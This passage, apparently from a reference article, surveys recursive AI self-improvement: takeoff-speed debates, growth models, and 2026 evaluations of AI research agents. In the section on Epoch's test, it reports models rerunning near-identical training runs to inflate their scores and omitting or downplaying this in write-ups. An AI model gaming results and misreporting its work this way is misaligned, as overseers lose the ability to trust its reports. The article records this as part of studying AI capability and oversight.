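Bostrom relied on it less. His 2014 book lists five paths to superintelligence:

- artificial intelligence
- emulation of a whole human brain on a computer
- biological enhancement, for example by genetic selection
- brain–computer interfaces
- better networks and organisations, which make people more capable collectively

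Three of these start from living people and need no machine that redesigns itself. Bostrom brought in self-improvement mainly at what he called the crossover, the point after which a system's progress comes mostly from its own actions rather than the work of others. A system that gets nine-tenths of its improvement from engineers has not reached the crossover, however intelligent it is. The crossover therefore matters mainly for how long a takeoff lasts.

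Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence. Recursive improvement is one, and the other three can work without it:

- **Scaling** means more computing power, larger models and more data. The report invites the reader to imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today. It would be hard to deny that they were superintelligent together, even if no single one exceeded a person. The main uncertainty is whether the growth in resources can last long enough.
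- **Paradigm shifts** are new kinds of AI, such as systems that run on chips modelled on neurons. Human researchers could discover them, but nobody can forecast when.
- **Collectives** are groups of AI agents that divide work among themselves, as a fully automated company might. A chief executive that could talk to every employee at once would need fewer layers of management. It is unclear how much a group of near-identical agents would gain beyond doing many things in parallel.

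Chalmers accepted something similar in his reply. He wrote that a being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did over five years would be many levels beyond us, even if its reasoning were no better than theirs. The pathways also overlap. A chip that AI helped to design adds to scale and is also a case of recursive improvement, so the historical record might never show which pathway led to a superintelligence.

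Yudkowsky's later work with Soares relies less on self-improvement than his earlier work on seed AI did. The central claim of their 2025 book is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. This claim does not depend on self-improvement, because it would apply equally to a superintelligence that engineers built by training ever larger models. Self-improvement could still affect how soon someone builds a superintelligence and how much warning people get.

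At the other extreme, Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in *The Age of Superintelligence*, include the ability to create better AI in their definition. Superintelligence exists if, for every cognitive test, there is either a model that does at least as well as humans or an AI that can create such a model in a finite time. An AI that was mediocre at most tests would therefore qualify if it was good enough at building other AI. Genewein and colleagues prevent the equivalent for people by limiting their human experts to the technology of 2010, so the experts can't get credit for what an AI they built could do.

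### Three meanings of "self"

Writers use "self-improvement" for at least three processes, which differ in what does the improving and what changes as a result.

One form of self-improvement is a program that edits its own code. The strictest example is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It starts with a program for its task and axioms that describe its hardware, its code and what counts as success. While it works, it searches for a proof that a rewrite would bring more success than leaving the code alone and searching further. When it finds such a proof, it makes the change. The rewrite can alter any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

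Requiring proof protects the machine from changes that only look useful, but it also limits how much the machine can improve. Genewein and colleagues point out that a Gödel machine needs complete knowledge of itself and is subject to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. The machine must therefore skip any beneficial rewrite whose benefit it can't prove, and it might run indefinitely without making a single rewrite. So even the purest form of self-improvement doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion.

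Schmidhuber claimed in his commentary on Chalmers that Gödel machines were well on the way to superintelligence. Chalmers was wary because their implementation lagged far behind the theory. Practical systems have since dropped the requirement to prove that a rewrite will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is an agent that rewrites its own code. Zhang and colleagues note that it still depends on external benchmarks and on criteria devised by people to judge whether a rewrite helped.

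In a second process, an AI designs its successor. Good's and Chalmers's arguments mainly concern this case. The designer need not change, so "self" refers to a line of systems, as when people say a family has improved itself over several generations. The distinction matters for motivation because a program that upgrades itself might expect to benefit, while one that builds a successor may be building its replacement.

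In a third process, an organisation of people and AI systems improves the tools with which it does research. Genewein and colleagues use "self" broadly enough to include this, and say that it means only that the process acts on itself. They describe three mechanisms, each with a parallel in human history:

- Better code and designs resemble genetic evolution, although an AI can change its design far faster than a species can.
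- Reusable data, such as proofs, papers and software, resemble culture. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, reached superhuman play by learning from its own games while its underlying design stayed fixed.
- Specialisation frees resources that a group can reinvest in more members and more specialisation. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food, however many books he had.

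Another distinction applies to all three. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) observes that many AI systems make training or chips more efficient without making the research process itself more efficient. Such gains can run out. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes between the following: changes to a system's code that may bring no benefit, as when a computer virus alters itself to escape detection; improvement within a fixed method; and improvement of the method itself. Only the last is fully recursive, and Zhang and colleagues judged in July 2026 that no deployed system had convincingly achieved it.

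Much current work falls in between. *ReSI* (2026) describes AIDE², an agent in which each accepted rewrite becomes the version that the next round edits. It also distinguishes loops constrained by a fixed outside test from open-ended loops that can also change the test. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds that researchers use "self-improvement" even for a model that only revises its own answer.

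### Does partial automation count?

The ambiguity became a public disagreement in 2026. In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, defined recursive self-improvement strictly, as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and said that "we are not there yet". Favaro and Clark thought the evidence pointed towards a different future, in which AI does most of the work of developing AI while people still choose the research directions and judge the results.

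Others applied the term "recursive self-improvement" to what was already happening. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of it in existing systems. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used the phrase for AI that helps speed up AI research. Genewein and colleagues take a middle position. They expect the most dramatic effects from full autonomy, but they say that weak loops that include people are arguably under way, such as AI-assisted chip design and the automated search for better neural networks. These writers could agree on every fact about current systems and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

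A definition based on autonomy also leaves out whether self-improvement amplifies itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes that this begins when a gain in AI's research ability adds more to future research than the rising difficulty of the work takes away, whatever the system's level of intelligence. The paper expresses this balance as a reproduction number, like the one that shows whether an epidemic is growing. A laboratory could pass this test while still employing people, and a fully autonomous system could fail it if each successor was a smaller advance than the last.

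An AI can build another AI without help and still not produce a better one. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer reports asking a commercially available AI to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. It did so from a single prompt, with no further help, but the new model was far weaker than the one that had made it. Conitzer attributed this to the small scale of the training run. In his work on machines that build machines, John von Neumann had argued that below a critical level of complexity each machine produces something simpler than itself, and that above it the products can become steadily more complex.

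People in the loop can still limit how fast the process runs. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the whole process would run at most ten times faster. Full autonomy removes that limit, which is a good reason to keep a separate term for it.

The boundary is hard to draw in practice. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that was trying to list the conditions under which it would make sense to pursue recursive self-improvement, and its members soon found they had to define the term. He describes an AI that does everything except approve its own next steps. A person approves each step but gradually loses the ability to follow the reasoning, and agrees because the AI argues that the step is safe. Such a system might not be fully autonomous under Favaro and Clark's definition. Conitzer compares the person to a judge deciding on bail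 who sees only that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk", and he doubts the judge would often overrule the program.

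## How fast could self-improvement run?

An AI that improves AI without human help might take centuries or an afternoon to reach superintelligence. The speed depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, and on how long each round of improvement takes. Early writers debated mostly the first factor, and mostly without equations. Economists and philosophers have since modeled the process with growth equations, in which a small change in assumptions can determine whether improvement slows down or keeps accelerating.

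### Bostrom's ratio

In his 2014 book, Bostrom wrote that the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, calls the equation "true by definition", so it predicts nothing without assumptions about how the two quantities change. Suppose a system does all the work on itself, so that optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, the system's intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and intelligence grows at a constant rate. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential.

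Bostrom thought that recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, differed greatly between the paths to superintelligence. Better diet and public health bring steeply diminishing returns. Organisations are also hard to improve, since people put enormous effort into them and the world still becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. AI might be much easier to improve. A project might lack only one last insight, a system that had just learned to read well could absorb the whole internet, and its owners could buy it far more hardware. Meanwhile optimization power, the design effort applied to the system, would rise, first because success attracts money and staff, and later because the system would do most of the work of improving itself.

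Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he could not exclude a slow one. Other writers use different cutoffs. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, counts a rise over months as a "hard" takeoff, so a six-month rise is hard on its scale but moderate on Bostrom's.

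Grace found the case for fast self-improvement weak. The easy gains from reading and extra hardware do not seem to require human-level ability, so developers would probably have used them up before a system reached that level. Extra effort also doesn't guarantee extra progress. She checked one example, renewable energy. Funding from rich countries jumped in the early 1980s, but she found surprisingly little relationship between the funding and several measures of progress.

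She also showed how weak a feedback loop can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its own staff use it too, but perhaps for only a couple of minutes a day, about 0.5% of their working time. The improvement therefore speeds up Google's next improvement by about 0.05%, so the loop would take a very long time to matter.

### Yudkowsky's question and Hanson's reply

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over the speed of takeoff in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, and debated it live in 2011. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed the disagreement as an open question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment": if an AI uses its thinking to develop faster computers or better algorithms for thinking, how much additional thinking does it gain?

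Yudkowsky introduced the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. A reactor's growth depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that result from one neutron. When k is below 1 the reaction dies away, and when it is above 1 the reaction grows exponentially. Fermi's reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, when fission products break down. If the neutrons released immediately had reached the same k on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy and used the reactor only as a simple case to start from.

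He then described three answers. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. If an amount of work w improves an AI by only the logarithm of w, reinvesting the gain adds almost nothing. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work return about 6.908, and 1,006.908 units return about 6.915. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1. An AI buys or steals far more computing power, rewrites its own software, and designs proteins that it uses to build still better hardware.

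Yudkowsky argued for the intelligence explosion partly from evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder to find along the way. He called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. He also pointed out that the people who invented farming, science and computers could not use them to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could make equivalent improvements to itself. His historical evidence is thin, but the second point identifies a real difference between AI and everything economists have measured.

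Hanson replied that innovation has never worked like this. He argued that most progress comes from many small improvements by different people and firms who trade with and copy one another, so one project seldom gets far ahead of the rest. Even when a single AI first matched a human, it would contribute only a tiny fraction of the world's progress in computer science. Yudkowsky attributed the "combustion" scenario to Hanson, although he noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. In this scenario, AIs do a growing share of the economy's thinking, and growth speeds up gradually. Hanson still forecast growth that is extreme by ordinary standards, with world output eventually doubling in somewhere between a month and a year. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether one system or a whole economy would speed up, and how abruptly.

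The history of AI supports Hanson on where improvements come from. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen steadily, and that most of the decline came from many small changes, with few breakthroughs. That doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's scenario, because one AI running as thousands of copies might make the small changes itself.

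### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed measuring takeoff by its effect on the world economy. By his definition, quoted by AI Impacts, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. At the recent growth rate of about 3% a year, output takes more than twenty years to double, while doubling in four years requires about 19%. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be the fastest economic growth in history, and it might last only a few years, a duration Bostrom would call moderate.

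Christiano expected a slow takeoff because it is easier to build a crude version of something than a good one, and a crude AGI would have almost as large an impact as a good one. He therefore expected weaker systems to transform the economy before the strongest ones existed. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern. He thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was that humans achieved vastly more than chimpanzees after a fairly small evolutionary change. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas engineers will make each early AI as useful as they can.

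Yudkowsky rejected economic growth as the measure of speed. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, in which case economic statistics would give no warning. His criticism of the measure is fair, because an AI could become dangerous before firms had reorganised to use it, but it doesn't show that such a sudden jump is likely.

The word "slow" has also caused confusion, because gradual progress can still be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares gradual progress to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The forecaster Tom Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

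### A growth equation

Most recent models replace these verbal positions with one equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as:

dA/dt = kA^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r expresses how strongly present capability feeds back into progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, and the percentage growth rate falls over time. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and the curve is a hyperbola with a vertical asymptote at a finite date, so the model has a singularity in the strict sense.

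Let k be 1 per year and let A start at 1, so that capability initially grows at the same speed in every case. The time needed to reach a level A, in years, is then (A^(1−r) − 1) / (1 − r) if r is not 1, and the natural logarithm of A if r is 1.

| Exponent r | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 years | 61 years | None |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 6.9 years | None |
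| 1.5 | 1.4 years | 1.9 years | At 2 years |

The three curves are hard to tell apart for the first few months, but they diverge later. Going from a tenfold to a thousandfold increase takes 57 years when r is 0.5, 4.6 years when r is 1, and about seven months when r is 1.5.

Ord is not sure that anyone who works on these models believes capability will become infinite. A hyperbola may describe part of the process well and then fail, as an exponential curve does when a growing population runs out of food. Even if the hyperbola fails early, capability may already have grown a great deal by then.

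### Why AI labour changes the exponent

The value of r depends on how research works. Recent models borrow their account of research from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed in 1995 that technology grows as follows:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time repeat some of each other's work or get in each other's way, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. The exponent β (beta) is above 0 because ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. If the number of researchers stays fixed, growth is slower than exponential because the exponent on A, 1−β, is below 1. In Jones's theory, technology can keep growing exponentially only because the population that supplies researchers also grows.

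Automated research removes the link to population. Let A now measure how efficiently AI software uses computing power, and suppose that AI can do research as well as a person. The amount of research labour is then the computing power C multiplied by the efficiency A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives:

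dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the earlier equation with r = 1+λ−β. Growth accelerates when λ is greater than β, meaning the extra researchers from each improvement more than make up for the growing difficulty of the work.

For example, suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles, which raises output by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Ideas also get harder to find, which reduces the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41. The growth rate therefore rises by 23% with every doubling, and r is 1.3. If β were 1, each doubling would cut the growth rate by 13%, and the process would slow down even though AI did all the research.

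This model describes an explosion in the number of AI researchers a given set of chips can run, while their intelligence stays the same. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also spend some of its effort on becoming more intelligent. He adds that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion, partly because nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence.

### Faster than exponential, with no asymptote

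Since every r above 1 gives a hyperbola, it is tempting to treat "faster than exponential" and "heading for a singularity" as the same thing. Ord shows that they are different by letting the speed of progress be any function of A, written f(A), instead of a power. Climbing from A to a slightly higher level takes a time equal to the size of the step divided by f(A). Adding up all the steps from the starting level to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

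t* = ∫ dA / f(A)

Capability reaches a singularity at t* only if the sum is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to stay positive throughout, so that progress never stops or reverses. For the row with r = 1.5 in the table, the sum is exactly 2 years.

If dA/dt = A log(A), the percentage growth rate keeps climbing, so A eventually outgrows any exponential. The growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. But A stays finite at every date, because the time needed to reach a given level of A grows as log(log(A)), which has no upper limit. With natural logarithms and a start at 2, A is about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

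Such an equation might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of that number. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor best known for forecasting a technological singularity, preferred this form for the same reason and thought a literal mathematical singularity unlikely. Ord accepts that the equation applies only in a narrow range of cases. A little duplicated effort would make growth slower than the equation predicts.

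### How long each round takes

A more important gap in these equations is that they treat improvement as continuous. In practice, it comes in rounds. People or AI must design a model, train it, and then use it to help develop the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

If self-improvement happens in rounds of fixed length, there can be no singularity, in the sense of capability becoming infinite in a finite time. Only a finite number of rounds fits into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, however large. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 and each round takes a year and adds A². Capability is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and it passes 3 million in the fifth. In the continuous version of this process, where A grows at a rate of A² per year, capability becomes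 infinite after one year.

A singularity needs rounds of self-improvement whose length shrinks towards zero. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, imagined AIs taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the AIs would then think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would take place in that time.

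Ord's theorem gives the general condition. A singularity occurs if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to infinity. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time has no limit, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies capability by a huge factor. If the rounds shrink only slightly faster, with the nth taking 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many of them fit into about a hundred years. A singularity then follows even from tiny, diminishing gains, as long as they add up to infinity.

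In practice, rounds of improvement cannot keep getting shorter forever. A new way of making chips takes decades, a better method of training a model takes months, and a change to the software around a model can take seconds. The fastest loops affect only a small part of AI research and would probably run out of gains if nothing else changed. If no round in Solomonoff's example could last less than a month, the first five doublings would take 46.5 months, and capability would then double every month. Growth would be a steady exponential from then on, but capability would still increase 4,096-fold each year.

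Ord thinks the following sequence is quite plausible. Growth starts at the exponential rate that human researchers sustain. As AI takes over more of the research, rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. When rounds reach their minimum length, growth settles at a much faster exponential rate, then levels off as AI approaches some limit. Growth that is faster than exponential for a time but never heads for a vertical asymptote is the normal case here, whereas it looked like a curiosity in the continuous equations.

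Nobody can tell from a stretch of data whether a singularity lies ahead. If a capability measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the one after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but continuing that pattern would never make it infinite in a finite time. Some measures also go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, the average time a system works between mistakes becomes infinite when it reaches 100% reliability on the tasks in question. Ord suggests that regulators might require AI companies to report their generation times.

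### Where AI research stands now

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), used historical data to judge whether the returns to AI research are high enough for the process to accelerate. Like Ord, they call the crucial number r, but theirs is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, which is λ/β in Jones's notation, whereas Ord's is an exponent. Both have a threshold of 1, because each exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but away from the threshold their values differ. In the example above, with λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, Ord's r is 1.3 and theirs is 1.6, so putting an estimate of one into the other's equation gives the wrong speed.

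Eth and Davidson concluded that feedback from automated research could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so r, as they define it, may well exceed 1. Their evidence does not suggest that software improves itself without such feedback. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that historical studies, including Eth and Davidson's, find that progress slows if research labour stays fixed.

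Cunningham and colleagues set out to measure the whole loop. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" and ask instead when AI progress becomes a self-sustaining acceleration, in which capability grows ever faster without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Their condition is that three numbers, multiplied together, exceed 1:

1. The return to research, which is the same λ/β in Jones's model. They estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
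2. The effect of AI capability on research effort, for which almost no data exist.
3. The effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability. They put it at about 6.5, using Epoch's benchmark index.

Since 1 × 6.5 is already known, the second number must be at least 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher on the index must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

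Actual gains appear to be smaller. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. Even if AI made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive over that period, as their survey answers suggest, the gain would be about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating on its own. However, the 9% is an average over the period, and they expect the figure to be rising, so the value for the latest models could be higher. They also call the calculation very rough, since laboratories publish little about how they split spending between staff and computing power.

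Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be confined to certain skills. AI could become much better at finding efficient algorithms, which is what self-improvement needs, without becoming much better at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. AI may also help with only part of the research. Suppose the cost of training a model is the sum of the costs of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. The total falls quickly at first. Once the improved process costs almost nothing, nearly all the remaining cost comes from the other, and progress stalls. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt".

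Forecasters have mostly expected self-improvement to fall short of an explosion. In a pilot study that the evaluation group METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power already grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from investment and 3 from more efficient algorithms, then round down. A self-improvement loop confined to software would speed up only the gains from algorithms.

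### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad also doubts an intelligence explosion because he considers sustained accelerating growth an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, and say that frictions usually slow finite systems long before any singularity. Ord replies that the growth need not last. If the ceiling lies many orders of magnitude above the starting point, even a short period of hyperbolic growth may produce a huge rise in capability. This is a good answer to the claim that growth must stop early, but proponents of an intelligence explosion still have to show that the ceiling is so high.

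The equations already include the difficulty of finding ideas as β. Falling returns on drug research show that β is large in that field, but not that it exceeds λ in AI research, and the drug industry never had a workforce that grew with each discovery. Thorstad's objection therefore counts against anyone who assumes, as Good did, that better researchers must lead to an explosion. It carries less weight against a model in which extra labour may or may not outweigh the difficulty.

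Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, and cites chess among other examples. Chess programs have gained Elo rating points at a fairly steady rate for decades. Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same record is linear in Elo points and exponential in odds, and neither scale is obviously the right one. The chess record therefore supports neither Thorstad's argument nor a claim of explosive progress. Whether a singularity occurs does not depend on the choice of scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm.

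He also cites physical limits, such as how small transistors can get and how much energy and capital are available. Proponents of these models can accept that such limits exist. Ord lists limits ranging from the most a silicon chip can do to the most any reasoner could infer from limited data, and warns that people too often assume an intelligence explosion would reach the highest one. Growth could stop far below the best possible intelligence, and different explosions could stop at different levels.

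### The compute bottleneck

A more specific objection is that AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips as well as thought. One estimate is that in 2024 only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went to final training runs, with most of the rest going to experiments. If a laboratory could suddenly run a million automated researchers but had no additional chips for experiments, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting. In the equations, L would grow rapidly but progress would barely speed up.

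Defenders of fast takeoff reply that better researchers could get more out of each experiment, for instance by choosing experiments better or testing ideas on smaller models. Whether they are right depends on how far labour can substitute for experimental computing power, and the evidence on this is poor. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and computing power research teams get and compare their progress, or at least ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as much of either.

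Small experiments may also be misleading. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic advances help mostly when developers train very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula. Capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing, so automated researchers could invent better algorithms that nobody had enough chips to use.

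The reply is that this pattern might result from the laboratories' own choices. Because they have bought more chips every year, they have had good reason to look for algorithms that work at large scale, and little reason to look for ones that do more with a fixed number of chips. Researchers who knew that the supply of chips had stopped growing might look for the second kind. No one has tested this, and a test would require the laboratories' circumstances to change.

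More capable AI can also get round the bottleneck by earning more revenue, which buys more chips. That loop is slower because people have to build factories, power supplies and data centres, and politics can disrupt it. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

A shortage of chips could keep growth from accelerating, but progress could still be very fast. Ord considers an AI workforce that makes research ten times faster but never speeds it up further. The growth curve would keep the shape it had under human researchers, with no explosion in any of the senses above, but each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

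## How much self-improvement has been seen?

The growth models depend on how much a better AI adds to AI research. In 2026 several groups measured parts of this by giving AI agents research problems and comparing their results with what people had achieved. None of these comparisons includes a second round, in which the improved AI does the research, so each is evidence about only one step of the self-improvement loop.

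### Tasks with a score

Agents do best when a computer can score every attempt. In PostTrainBench, for example, an agent tries to improve a small published model through post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on a large body of text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark, the best system scored 23.2% in March 2026 and 44.7% by August. The August system was Locus, which the company Intology built around Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 without special software scored 34.1%, so about half of the rise since March came from the software around the model.

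These scores mix skill at writing code with skill at choosing what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two by having the model under test choose the experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist malicious prompts, and each attempt could use one chip for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many from leading laboratories and universities, to work under the same conditions. At least two experts tried each task, and the best human attempt set the standard.

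The main measure is how efficiently a researcher uses computing time. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing time to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), based on seven tasks because it refused an eighth. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, doubling took 14 months.

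The quality of the final results has improved much more steadily. Measured against the expert's final score, regardless of the computing time used, performance has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models reach a good answer much sooner, but their best answers are improving at the same rate as before. Although saving chip time lets a laboratory test more ideas, the final score is a closer measure of what would make the next model better.

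TasteVal also provides a little evidence on whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, instead of waiting. It then used its computing time 1.38 times as efficiently, at 53% higher total cost. That supports the case for a fast takeoff, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero.

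Researchers at the frontier often have no reliable score to work towards. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts never tried the harder version, so their results might have fallen too.

### New ideas and open questions

An intelligence explosion probably requires more than tuning known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions AI systems had submitted by how much each departed from published work. None contained a component missing from the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The company Prime Intellect had agents try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

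This is weaker evidence of a human advantage than it looks, because none of the experts' submissions to TasteVal contained a new component either. Of those submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% modified a published component. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method by which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had been trained on the SDPO paper, which matters because an agent's apparent discovery may come from its training data (METR, 2026).

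Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. People caught the inflated results here, but in a loop without people, the next round would build on them.

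Newer models did better, but they appeared to have memorised the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several negative experiments. The models therefore struggled to implement known ideas as well as to come up with new ones. However, Epoch tested only one task, and SDPO was a successful method. Most research ideas fail, so a capable human team with the same budget might also have missed the target.

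Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set agents a looser task. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, then asked members of the original teams to grade the results. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to AI models, and separate credits for chips.

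The graders gave the two resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not fix. They also proposed hypotheses much like the original teams', but dropped the promising ones after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The AI reviewer available to the agents never accepted their drafts in fifteen rounds, and they responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

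Two questions are a small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. The failures do not seem to be specific to one model, though, since nearly all of them recurred when GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on one of the questions. The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

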